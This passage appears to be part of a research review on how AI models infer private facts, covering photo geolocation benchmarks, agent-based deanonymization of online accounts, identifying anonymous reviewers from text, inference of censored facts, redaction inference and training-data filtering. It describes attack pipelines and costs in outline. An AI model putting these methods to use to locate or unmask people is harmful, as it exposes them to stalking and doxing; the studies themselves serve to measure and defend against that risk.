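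More reasoning before replying mainly reduced direct leakage. Under the ordinary prompt, raising GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning effort from low to high cut direct leakage from 18.1 to 4.9 percent, while inferential leakage on the first guess fell from 42.2 to 35.4 percent. Whether the memory named the condition made little difference. When the researchers removed the names and kept only details such as medical supplies, leakage on the first guess under the privacy prompt was 20.6 percent, compared with 21.0 percent when the names were included.

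InferPriv combines a propensity (what assistants put into their replies on ordinary errands) with a capability (what a reader can infer from those replies). The same reader, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the replies of all five assistants, so the differences between them reflect propensity. The absolute percentages also depend on the reader, as do the leakage scores of Glukhov and colleagues. Luna had instructions to look for private attributes, while a hotel clerk would be thinking about the booking. The study had no human readers, so it didn't measure how much a clerk would notice.

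### Where was this photo taken?

Stalkers located people from photographs before chatbots could. In a widely reported 2019 case, a man found the home of the Japanese singer Ena Matsuoka with the help of a reflection in her eyes in a selfie. Attackers who use chatbots may no longer need much skill or patience, and benchmarks can estimate how much less they need.

Many older collections of test photographs contain famous landmarks. A model can place the Eiffel Tower in Paris from memory, so testing it on such pictures reveals little about the risk to someone who posts a picture from their garden. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes DoxBench, a set of 500 photographs that the researchers took with iPhones in six areas of California. Some show an identifiable person in a public place, some show a home and its surroundings, and some show both. A separate group contains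 reflections, in imitation of the Matsuoka case. Because the pictures were new, the models could not have memorized their locations.

The researchers counted an answer as precise if it fell within 1,850 feet (564 meters) of the truth, the radius that California privacy law uses to define precise geolocation. They tested 13 models and 268 people without special training, who could search the web. With one guess per photograph, the people gave precise answers 6.0 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 19.7 percent, GPT-5 17.4 and OpenAI's o3 14.7. The models were least accurate on the photographs whose locations would be most damaging to reveal. Accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points from pictures of people in public places to pictures of homes, and by another 3 for pictures showing both people and homes. It was lowest for reflections, at 3.5 percent.

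Refusals and non-answers complicate the comparison. GPT-4o was precise on 6.0 percent of the photographs, no better than the untrained people, but it gave a usable address for only 13 percent, so nearly half of the answers it did give were precise. When the researchers asked it to describe the visible clues first, it answered 74 percent of the photographs it had previously left out, which suggests that its low score was due more to declining to answer than to being unable to. The same caution applies to the Claude models, which answered between 9 and 24 percent of the time. Median errors don't correct for this, because Luo and colleagues calculated them only from the answers a model gave. GPT-4o had the lowest median error, 0.4 km, despite giving so few usable addresses.

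Luo and colleagues also combine the answer rate and the errors into one score in bits, which measures how far an answer narrows down the world's land area. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 17 bits and the untrained people about 13. But every photograph in the main set came from California, and narrowing the world down to that state is worth about 8.5 bits. Much of either score may therefore reflect recognizing the state, which matters far less to the person in the picture than the last few bits do.

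In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested models on 525 outdoor photographs from around the world. To remove landmarks, they discarded images that a program scored as close matches to descriptions such as "a photo of a landmark", then inspected the rest by eye. Using a structured procedure with web search, Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7 percent of the remaining pictures within 1 km of their true location and 58.5 percent within 25 km, while GPT-5 mini placed 17.0 and 48.4 percent. The procedure cost less than 20 cents per picture. When asked plainly, without this procedure, GPT-5 mini placed only 7.6 percent within 1 km.

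Gemini's median error was 9 km, but its mean error was 521 km because a few guesses landed on the wrong continent. The mean can therefore be misleading, and the median is closer to what a typical user faces.

Some pictures still contained writing after landmarks were removed. Signs were among the clues for 69 percent of the pictures that Gemini placed within 1 km of their true location. In one example, three shop signs led the model to a shopping district in Austin, Texas. None of the shops is a landmark, and working out where all three stand together requires inference, but web search supplied part of the answer. The result is clearer evidence of what an attacker with these tools could do than of how much the model derived.

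Recall from training data is harder to rule out than in DoxBench, because 479 of the 525 photographs came from datasets that were already public, including 97 from DoxBench itself. The other 46 were the researchers' own. Shi and colleagues do not report separate results for these 46, which would have been a simple check.

### Recognizing the photographer instead of the place

Even without memorized answers, a score can be too high if a program has access to other pictures by the same photographer. Specialized programs for locating photographs rely on reference data, a large collection of pictures with known coordinates that they learn from or search for a match. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined who had taken the pictures in five common benchmarks. In four of them, between 56 and 98 percent of the test images came from photographers who also had pictures in the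 reference data. One person's pictures tend to share a camera, a framing style and a home region, so a program can match a test image to others by the same photographer and get the location right without recognizing anything about the place.

To measure the effect, the researchers rebuilt the reference data for two of the benchmarks so that no photographer appeared in both the reference data and the test images. Because having less data could also reduce accuracy, they made a control set of the same size by removing pictures at random. On OpenStreetView-5M, a collection of street-level images, random removal changed the share of images placed in the right country by at most 1.2 percentage points for the three programs they studied most closely. Separating the photographers lowered that share by 27 to 39 points.

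The ranking changed as a result. These are the six methods that had led on a sample of 5,000 images, out of eleven tested:

| Method | Right country, standard data | Rank | Right country, photographers separated | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLONK | 73.6% | 1 | 46.9% | 4 |
| GeoRanker | 70.8% | 2 | 47.8% | 3 |
| Nearest-neighbor search | 70.7% | 3 | 42.4% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66.4% | 4 | 66.4% | 1 |
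| QuadTree classifier | 60.4% | 5 | 20.2% | 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57.9% | 6 | 57.9% | 2 |

Gemini and GPT-6.1 Sol are general models that use no reference data, so their scores stayed the same while the specialized programs fell below them. The two models also rose from third and fifth place to first and second on the other benchmark, a set of pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. An ordinary chatbot is likely to be better than a specialized program at locating a stranger's holiday picture, because the photographer is not in any database. The published rankings had made specialized programs look like the main threat to location privacy.

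Separating the photographers left some regions with no reference pictures, which would hurt any program that depends on them. Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on test images from areas that still had reference pictures, and the drop was nearly as large, at 25 to 36 points. They also found that the nearest-neighbor search's best match came from the test image's own photographer 58 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent if the program had chosen among pictures at a similar distance regardless of who took them.

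The general models could have memorized the Flickr pictures, which had been online with their coordinates for years. If they had, many of their guesses should have been almost exact, but only about 0.5 percent of either model's guesses fell within 10 meters of the true location. For a specialized program whose database happened to contain some of the test images, the figure was 14 percent.

Of the 5,000 street-level images, 274 had their GPS coordinates printed on them, where a model could read them. This flaw could explain most of the 348 images that Gemini placed within 1 km, but it doesn't account for Gemini's lead over the specialized programs. Even if Gemini got all 274 right by reading the coordinates, it would still have named the right country for about 64 percent of the others.

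## Experiments in naming the person behind an account

After a model has worked out a stranger's city, job and hobbies, it still has to find the one person who fits them all. Researchers use the term deanonymization for linking an account without a real name to its owner, or to another account the same person runs. Researchers who test this on truly anonymous accounts usually cannot tell whether a name is right, and they expose someone whenever it is.

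Lermen and colleagues, whose February 2026 study is the most detailed on the subject, found two ways around this. One was to start with people who were not anonymous. Some users of Hacker News, a technology forum, link from their forum profile to their page on LinkedIn, a professional networking site. The researchers had a language model remove anything from these accounts that led straight to the owner, then tested whether an attack could restore the link. The model removed names, personal websites, social media handles and code repositories. It kept universities, locations, interests and mentions of a colleague or a local café, because searching for those last two finds the colleague or the café rather than the account's owner.

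The other way was to cut one person's history in two and see whether a model could match the halves. The researchers divided the histories of users of the discussion site Reddit, some by community and others by date. When dividing by date, they left out a year in the middle so that the two halves would not discuss the same news. This method makes the correct answer certain, but someone who writes under one name is probably more consistent than someone who keeps a second account secret.

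Lermen and colleagues posted a summary on the forum LessWrong, where a reader objected that none of these users were trying to stay anonymous. The researchers accept that the share of people they identified may be too high for this reason. They argue that the rate of wrong names should still apply to real accounts, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about an ordinary profile. This argument is less convincing for people who have left no identifying traces.

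### Searching the open web

The most realistic experiment used an agent that ran its own web searches. Lermen and colleagues gave it a summary of each of 338 Hacker News users and asked who the person was. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, for a recall of 67 percent and a precision of 90 percent, and gave no name for 86. The published counts leave one user unaccounted for. Each profile cost $1 to $4. The researchers withheld the agent, the exact prompts and the tool settings to prevent misuse.

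Results on two small groups of Reddit users were weaker. The agent correctly named 13 of 25 people who posted in academic communities, at 72 percent precision, and 9 of 36 who had asked for career advice, at 90 percent. Many of the career posts discussed software work without mentioning an employer or a project.

The researchers also tried the agent on people whose names they did not know. Anthropic had published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, 125 of them with scientists, after redacting some details. The agent tried to identify 33 of the scientists who had talked about their past research, and named 11. Lermen and colleagues checked these by hand, accepted nine, and rejected two because the transcript contradicted the named person's academic record. They had no answer key, so they accepted a match if they found it persuasive. In January, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful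 Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) had already reported linking six of 24 interviews with the scientists to specific published works, for less than 50 cents per attempt.

The nine scientists identified were 27 percent of the scientists attempted but only 7 percent of the scientists in the collection. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) later went through all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. Most of the other interviewees were not researchers and presumably had no published work that a search could match.

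### How much the reasoning step adds

Web search engines are opaque, so Lermen and colleagues measured the model's own contribution on a fixed list of accounts instead. For each of 987 LinkedIn profiles, they looked for the owner's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users.

The attack had four steps. First, a model extracted the identifying details from each person's text and wrote a short profile. A search step then converted every profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and picked the 100 nearest candidates. Next, one model chose the most likely candidate, or none, and a stronger model examined that one match. Finally, the researchers used the model's stated confidence to decide which names to keep.

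The table shows the share of the 987 people that each version found at three levels of precision.

| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extraction and search only | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| With reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

The classical baseline identified one person out of 987. It adapts the Netflix Prize method to 332 attributes such as employers, schools and programming languages, which are very different from the film ratings the method was designed for. The gap is much narrower on the Netflix data itself. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents identified 79.2 percent of people in the setting with the fewest known ratings, against 56.0 percent for a classical method. Much of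 the rise from 0.1 to 45.1 percent therefore comes from the model's ability to use ordinary prose.

The reasoning step raised recall at 99 percent precision from 4.4 to 45.1 percent. This tenfold gain is real, but a few errors could change it substantially. A recall of 4.4 percent is 43 people, and one wrong name added to 43 right ones is enough to miss the precision target, so the figure mostly depends on how soon the search-only version made its first confident mistake. Even at 45.1 percent recall, the version with reasoning could make only about four mistakes before precision fell below 99 percent. In their analysis of different list sizes, Lermen and colleagues give 33.0 percent for what appears to be the same setting. Recall at 90 percent precision doubled from 26.3 to 54.2 percent, and this gain depends less on a few errors.

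Longer candidate lists made the task only a little harder. At 90 percent precision, the version with reasoning found 68.3 percent of people among 1,000 candidates and 55.2 percent among 89,000. Extrapolating this trend to a million candidates gives about 45 percent, but nobody has tested a list that long.

How much a person had written mattered more. In the Reddit histories divided by community, the researchers used only opinions about films and found 8.5 percent of 9,781 users at 90 percent precision. That share was 3.1 percent among users who mentioned only one film in both halves and 48.1 percent among those who mentioned ten or more. In the histories divided by date, where each half had at least 100 comments on any subject, the researchers used the full attack and found about a third of users at 99 percent precision.

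### When most accounts have no match

Every person in the experiments above could be found, but a real attacker would also encounter many accounts whose owners are not on the list or have no public presence under their own names.

Suppose someone runs the agent on 10,000 accounts, of which only 1,000 have a true match. If it finds 67 percent of those matches, as it did on Hacker News, it gives 670 right names. If it also gives a wrong name to 7.4 percent of all 10,000 accounts, the rate suggested by its 25 errors among 338 Hacker News users, it gives 740 wrong names. Only 48 percent of its names are then right, compared with 90 percent on Hacker News, even though the agent is no worse.

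The 7.4 percent is an assumption, because the Hacker News experiment included nobody without a match. An agent might stay silent more often when nobody fits, or it might settle for someone similar. Lermen and colleagues measured this with the Reddit histories they had divided by date, adding 5,000 users whose other half was missing from the list. They use the formula

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)

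where π is the share of accounts that have a match, T is the share of these that get the right name, F is the share of these that get a wrong name, and N is the share of accounts without a match that get any name at all. In the example, π is 0.1, T is 0.67, and F and N are both 0.074.

Lermen and colleagues' attacker raises the confidence cutoff until precision goes from 48 percent back to 90 percent. In the example, that would mean cutting the wrong names from 740 to 74 without losing any right ones. In practice, a stricter cutoff also loses some of the right names, so recall falls. Lermen and colleagues report that recall levels off at around 9 percent, even if only one account in 10,000 has a match.

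This last result is much less certain than it looks. If only one account in 10,000 has a match and recall is 9 percent, 90 percent precision requires the attack to name the wrong person for no more than about one unmatched account in a million. The test had 5,000 unmatched accounts, so the result depends on the attack having named nobody for any of them at the strictest cutoffs. Zero errors in 5,000 is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.06 percent, and at that rate fewer than 2 percent of the names would be right. The paper's analysis supports the claim that a cautious attacker can keep precision high when a fair share of accounts have matches, but it doesn't establish whether this holds when only one in 10,000 does.

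### The price of a name

Cost per identification is a useful measure because most anonymous accounts have been protected mainly by nobody taking the trouble to identify them. At $1 to $4 per profile, the 226 correct names on Hacker News cost roughly $1.50 to $6 each. In the invented example, the attacker pays for all 10,000 accounts to get 670 correct names, so each costs about $15 to $60, and somebody still has to separate them from the 740 wrong ones. A price per profile can therefore mislead unless it is reported with the share of people who can be found and the cost of checking the names.

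Lermen and colleagues argue that models change deanonymization mainly by lowering its cost, rather than by exceeding human skill. They write that a skilled investigator would also recognize the clues their attack used. In The Verge's *AI agents unmask anonymous online accounts*, Lermen said that "the economics are totally different now". Luc Rocher, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied in the same article that the algorithms "remain far from what humans can do" and that privacy is not dead.

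Both could be right, since an investigator might beat the agent on any single account and still be far too expensive to use on thousands. Lermen and colleagues estimate that the agent does in minutes what could take an investigator hours, but they did not report having investigators try the same profiles, so their study doesn't measure the time saved or the difference in skill.

### Search, memory and inference

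Lermen and colleagues also could not tell how much their models had memorized. They suspect that most training sets include Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn. They think memorization cannot fully explain the results, because the models did better when they reasoned for longer.

Wen and Li tested models with and without web search. They used 822 invented interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and linked to pages about themselves. A model worked facts from those pages into each interview, and the researchers removed direct identifiers. The five best of 15 model configurations named between 47.0 and 48.3 percent of the people. Without search, three models whose weights anyone can download still named 15 to 28 percent.

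Wen and Li also recorded when each correct name first appeared. One of the three models, Kimi K3, searched for the right name before or just as any result could have supplied it in 22.4 percent of all interviews, and apparently picked it up from the results in 19.1 percent. When Wen and Li reran both groups of interviews without search, Kimi K3 still gave the right name in 81 percent of the first group and 25 percent of the second. This model therefore often used search to confirm a name it had already come up with. The Gemini models relied far more on names they found while searching. These percentages should not be applied to the general public, because the people in the study had all put the relevant facts online under their own names.

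A test can also exclude search from the start. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, ran two older open models offline and acknowledged that stronger models might do better. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave current models a single text with no tools, no list of candidates and no writing samples. Their main set was 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote anonymously for ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2020. One team member had the true names because he had been a program chair of the conference. He ran this part alone, and nobody else on the team saw the reviews.

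Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 55 percent of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 49 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol in 22 percent. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving Fable the conference's public list of reviewers raised its score from 55 to 76 percent. It could have scored at most 84 percent, because some reviewers had opted out of the list. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public, so the model could not have recalled the answers.

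Fable did need to be familiar with the writers to identify them. Desai and colleagues separately asked the models to rate how familiar they were with each name, from 0 to 3. Fable identified the writers it rated 0 in none of their reviews and those it rated 3 in 76 percent. It gave the right username for 31 percent of recent Reddit comments overall, 69 percent for users with more than 500 posts in the community over the past year, and 2 percent for users with none. Piper's experience with her drafts is therefore typical of people who publish a lot, but it is a poor guide to the risk for everyone else.

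The same study weakens the argument from longer reasoning. On Reddit accounts that were only slightly familiar to Fable, raising the reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased its accuracy from 8 to 38 percent, although it had nothing to search. This group had only 19 accounts. Desai and colleagues compare the effect to how reasoning helps models retrieve rare facts. If they are right, a gain from reasoning does not prove that a model is relying less on memory, though the names still count as derived, as with Piper's drafts.

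Content as well as style can identify a reviewer. Among recent published reviews from journals that disclose their reviewers, Fable named the reviewer for 80 percent of the reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and 17 percent of the others. Desai and colleagues tried to separate the effect of topic from that of writing in research papers. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each of 34 new papers and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. At least one of the two was a co-author for 12 percent of the papers. This rose to 53 percent when the model was given the title and abstract. When it read the full text and was asked who wrote it, the figure was 76 percent.

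Their results also bear on the base-rate problem, because many of the recent texts were by writers the models did not know. Fable correctly identified who wrote 27 percent of the recent texts. It gave its answer a confidence of at least 25 percent for a quarter of the texts, and 87 percent of those answers were correct.

Refusals also complicate these tests. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens repeated Piper's test with Claude Opus 4.7 and found that it could identify even a very minor blogger. A follow-up post, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, reported that the next release, Opus 4.8, refused far more often and never gave the right name. Readers disagreed about whether the model had lost the ability or had learned not to use it. One noticed wrong guesses that seemed suspiciously close to the truth, while another pointed out that Opus 4.8 had also got worse at unrelated tasks.

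A few informal trials are not enough to decide between these explanations, and the way a tester accesses the model can change the result. Desai and colleagues got no answer from Fable on 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Anthropic's coding tool, but on only 14 through the API. Wen and Li looked at what models did before refusing. When told not to identify anyone, Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody in 143 interviews, but its searches had turned up the right person's name in 62 percent of them.

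## Experiments that withhold a fact and see whether the model infers it

Most of the people identified in those experiments had left writing or facts about themselves that a model could have read in training. Some secrets may not be in the training data at all, and critics doubt that a model could reveal those. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised this objection to a filter for nuclear conversations that Anthropic developed with the US government's nuclear experts (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). According to the AI Now Institute, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the filter is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Others reply that a model can infer a missing fact from traces of it in other documents. Researchers can test this by removing a fact from the training data,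 leaving in the evidence for it, and asking the model for the fact.

### What the two sides disagree about

Khlaaf's objection is strongest for facts that people discovered by measurement. If the results of a secret test never appeared in public, and two different results would fit everything the model has read, the model can only guess which is right, however much it reasons. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker also call the focus on AI-enabled chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "hypothetical and narrow", and argue that it has crowded out discussion of how armed forces already use AI for surveillance and targeting. Those uses also involve drawing conclusions from data, so her objection applies to secrets the data doesn't contain, not to inference by AI in general.

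The reply is strongest when public documents settle the answer but nobody has put them together. People have drawn sensitive conclusions from public documents without AI. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post from Princeton's technology policy center (CITP), recounts how the undergraduate John Aristotle Phillips designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information, and how the government then classified his work. The episode shows that officials may treat a conclusion as secret even when every premise was public. It doesn't prove that public sources contained everything a weapon requires, because a paper design might not work.

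Both sides can accept that a model is only as good as its training data, since a model that infers a fact from that data still depends on it. They disagree about whether the available documents contain enough evidence to determine the secrets that matter, and whether a model could combine that evidence if it were there. In most of the experiments below, the researchers made sure that the evidence was sufficient, so the results mainly help answer the second question.

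### Finding Paris from distances

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) introduced this type of experiment. It investigated whether a model could work out a fact that its developers had censored from the training data if indirect evidence remained. This would require out-of-context reasoning, which means inferring a fact from evidence spread across training documents, with none of that evidence in the prompt.

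The researchers gave five well-known cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) meaningless labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which means they gave the finished model extra training, on short documents about where each labeled city lay in relation to other, named cities. One document might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. All the named cities were at least 2,000 km away, so that no close neighbor would make the answer obvious. The researchers also added small random errors to the distances to keep the model from matching them to memorized figures.

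No single document reveals the city, because one distance only places it somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance usually shows which of the two is correct. The model had 5,045 documents for each city, which is far more evidence than three distances.

After training, the researchers asked which city the label stood for, which country the city was in and what people ate there. The prompts contained no distances, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Across ten fine-tuned copies, GPT-3.5 named the correct city 56 percent of the time. It also gave the correct local food a 57 percent probability when the wrong options came from neighboring countries, although none of the training documents mentioned food.

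A model might often output "Paris" only because it is a common answer to questions about cities. To test this, Treutlein and colleagues shuffled the prompts and measured how often the model answered "Paris" to questions about the other labels. A model that always named one of the five cities, but had not inferred which label stood for which city, would score 20 percent on average. GPT-3.5 consistently scored higher.

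Using famous cities still made the task easier. A model that had only worked out that City 50337 was somewhere in northern France or Belgium would probably guess Paris. Such guessing cannot fully explain the model's success, because it could also pick the right city from a list that included others in the same country.

### Four other tasks

The other four tasks used hidden facts from mathematics. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5 on all five.

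| Task | What the training documents contained | Hidden fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions from a labeled city | Which city it is | Correct name 56% of the time |
| Coins | Results of coin flips | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but some sign of learning |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of a labeled function | The rule, such as x + 14 | Correct definitions for most simple functions |
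| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from one of two functions, without labels | Which two functions | Poor, but above the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden ones and zeros were odd or even | The value of each | 80% probability on the correct value |

The coin task shows how much evidence a model can combine. One coin came up heads 70 percent of the time and another 80 percent, and telling them apart with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips. GPT-3.5 seldom stated the bias correctly, but the probabilities it assigned to possible answers showed that it had learned something about the bias. Copies trained on the 80 percent coin gave that figure a higher probability than copies trained on the other coin did, and the researchers could use these probabilities to tell which coin a copy had been trained on in 22 of 24 cases.

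In the function task, GPT-3.5 could write definitions for functions as unusual as x + 883, so it was not just repeating familiar examples. It struggled with rules that combined multiplication and addition. When it had to apply one hidden function to the output of another, it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points, even though its training included such combinations of other functions. This weakness matters because deriving many secrets would require several inferences in a row.

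The researchers compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on four tasks, leaving out the function task because of its cost, and GPT-4 did better on all four. On three of them, GPT-4 was better at stating the hidden fact even though the two models predicted new examples of the training material about equally well. On the cities task, GPT-4 may have done better partly because it had learned the training documents better. Its average error in predicting distances was about 180 km, compared with 280 km for GPT-3.5. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI may have built or fine-tuned them differently.

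Treutlein and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 by putting up to 200 of the documents in its prompt instead of training it on them. The model did worse this way on every task and essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. The researchers conclude that the trained model probably worked out the hidden facts during training, since it could hardly have done so by recalling the documents when questioned. But they did not let the model reason step by step about the documents in its prompt, and they report that GPT-4 did better in preliminary trials. Today's reasoning models would probably do much better with the documents in the prompt, so the comparison doesn't show that training is generally the better way to derive a fact.

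### Combining remembered facts with new evidence

In many realistic cases, some of the evidence is in the training data and the rest is in the prompt. When Claude recognized Piper's drafts, it knew her style from training but had not seen the drafts before. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) built an artificial version of this situation in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. Abduction is inference to the best explanation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained.

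The researchers used three fictitious chatbots with odd habits, two borrowed from an earlier study and one of their own. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers describing each chatbot, and checked that these contained no examples of the habits. They then started a conversation in which the model appeared to have already given several answers in one chatbot's manner, and asked it what its name was and how it behaved.

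GPT-4o could infer the name Pangolin from answers in German. It mostly failed on the other two names, and GPT-4o mini struggled with all three. Seeing Axolotl's answers made GPT-4o less likely to give the name Axolotl. Such experiments therefore need to compare the model's answers with those it gave before seeing any evidence, as the leakage measures of Glukhov and colleagues do.

The models described the habits more accurately than they named the chatbots. Describing a habit takes less inference, because the examples were in the conversation and a model could see from them that the answers were in German. To name the chatbot, a model had to connect those examples with a description from its training. One success out of three is a modest result, and Pangolin's habit is by far the easiest to notice.

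Other researchers have found that models can draw conclusions about themselves. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews several such results. In one, a model fine-tuned on insecure code could say that it writes insecure code. In another, a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act more generally as if it lived in the 19th century. These models generalized from scattered examples to something no document stated, and the material was more natural than numbered cities. However, the conclusions were about the model's own behavior, which its training had directly shaped, so they are weaker evidence that a model can infer a hidden fact about the outside world.

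### Guessing what a redaction hides

Redacted documents are closer to real secrets, because someone has removed a fact and left the text around it. *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk* (Rollings and Oard, 2025) gives the example of a classified message sent to Colin Powell in 1987. The US government released it twice, with different passages blacked out. One version mentions a discussion about restructuring Egypt's debt for military purchases. The other hides the references to Egypt but leaves in a question about whether American aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean were nuclear. A newspaper had earlier reported that Egypt had let a nuclear-powered US Navy ship through the Suez Canal for the first time. Together, the three texts suggest that the United States was considering debt relief to help secure passage for such ships.

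To study the problem on a larger scale, Rollings and Oard used 4,000 questions from HotpotQA, a public collection in which each answer depends on two Wikipedia paragraphs. The answers stood in for secrets. For each question, a program received ten paragraphs, including the two it needed. The researchers treated one of these two as a document under review for release and the other nine as already public. They removed each sentence of that document in turn and checked whether the program could still answer.

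A secret has "exposure" if the program answers correctly before any redaction, and "reducible exposure" if removing just one sentence can make the answer wrong. The number of secrets with exposure minus the number with reducible exposure is the number that no single redaction would protect. The table shows results for four programs, using the prompt that gave each language model the most correct answers.

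| Program | Secrets exposed | Protected by removing one sentence | Still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Retriever | 2,722 | 639 | 2,083 |
| GPT-4o | 2,370 | 990 | 1,380 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,935 | 1,032 | 903 |
| Older neural network | 1,697 | 261 | 1,436 |

Beam Retriever, a program specialized for this kind of question, did best. The scoring may have favored it, since an answer counted only if it matched the expected wording exactly, and a chatbot is more likely to word a correct answer differently.

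The last column does not measure derivation alone. Rollings and Oard point out that a program may keep answering correctly because it already knows the answer, or because another sentence in the same paragraph or the public paragraphs provide enough information. GPT-4o and Llama were trained on a great deal of Wikipedia, so they may well have remembered some answers. But memory cannot be the main reason overall, because the older network had not learned from Wikipedia before this task, yet 85 percent of its correct answers survived every redaction, compared with 58 percent of GPT-4o's. The remaining text must often have contained enough clues. Asking the language models the same questions without any paragraphs would show how many answers they already knew.

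A document that looks safe when a reviewer tests it with one model may still reveal its secret to another. For 639 secrets, removing the right sentence would have stopped Beam Retriever from inferring the secret. Removing the sentences identified from GPT-4o's results would have protected fewer than half of these.

There is much less evidence from real redactions. In Magonia's *Using A.I. to Expose Redacted Sensitive Information*, a security researcher describes showing ChatGPT a page from Luis Elizondo's book *Imminent* on which the US Department of Defense had blacked out the location of Elizondo's office. ChatGPT suggested several places, one of which appeared unredacted a few pages later in the book. The researcher took this to be the hidden location. That may well be right, but ChatGPT made several guesses at a question with few plausible answers, and its training data may have included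 information about Elizondo's career. The post also gives no count of other redactions that ChatGPT failed to infer.

### Removing a whole topic from the training data

Developers can try to keep a model ignorant of hazardous topics by filtering them out of its training data, but this would achieve little if the model could easily derive what they removed. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested filtering on models they trained from scratch. The largest had about a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A program ranked web documents by medical content, and the researchers removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20 percent of the text.

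The filtered models were clearly worse at predicting the correct answers to medical questions, while their general knowledge hardly changed. These small models had therefore not reconstructed medicine from biology and everyday text, which supports Khlaaf's side of the dispute. They kept some medical ability, but the filter had also left some medical passages in documents about other subjects. When the researchers blanked out individual medical words and phrases instead of removing whole documents, the largest model's loss on medical questions, a measure of how badly it predicts the right answers, rose by 3.04 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 1.27 when whole documents were removed. Much of the medical ability that survived document filtering was therefore probably recalled from leftover passages rather than derived. But blanking out words and phrases also hurt the model's biology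 more, so some of the difference may come from the loss of related knowledge that the model could have reasoned from.

Filtering is easy to undo if someone can train the model further. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model. When Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with repeated training against medical text, the model needed about 20 times as much. Medical knowledge returns more slowly than these numbers imply. Further training on medical articles teaches the model their vocabulary and style, which improves its predictions even if it learns few new facts, and the unfiltered model had no such extra training.

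Glarou and Jaggi also cite an earlier study, *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien and colleagues, as evidence that filtering lasts much longer than attempts to make a finished model forget. Their own experiments don't compare the two directly, because they applied a common forgetting method only to models they had already filtered. That method raised the amount of medical text needed by 34 to 47 percent.

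Neither result tests the situation Treutlein and colleagues imagined, in which a filter removes every statement of a fact but misses the indirect evidence. Filtering out a whole subject also removes most of that evidence, so a model that fails afterwards might still have inferred the fact if the evidence had remained. The failure does suggest that filtering out a subject identified in advance is a reasonable defense against a model deriving the fact unaided, at least for small models.

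### Models trained only on old text

Training a model only on text from before a cutoff date withholds thousands of facts at once. If the cutoff is 1931, the model cannot have read about later discoveries, but researchers know what they were. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version of this test in February 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he suggested training an AI system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would regard success as a sign of artificial general intelligence.

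In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They describe such "vintage" models as free of contamination by construction, but theirs knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier, smaller version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his legislation. They explain that later facts can enter through misdated documents or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Modern software for transcribing scanned pages sometimes inserts them too.

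Such leaks make any apparent foresight suspect. In one experiment, Levine and colleagues measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, but most steeply for those of the 1950s and 1960s. Events of the 1930s and 1940s may have been less surprising because they resembled the world described in the model's training data, or because that data included text about them.

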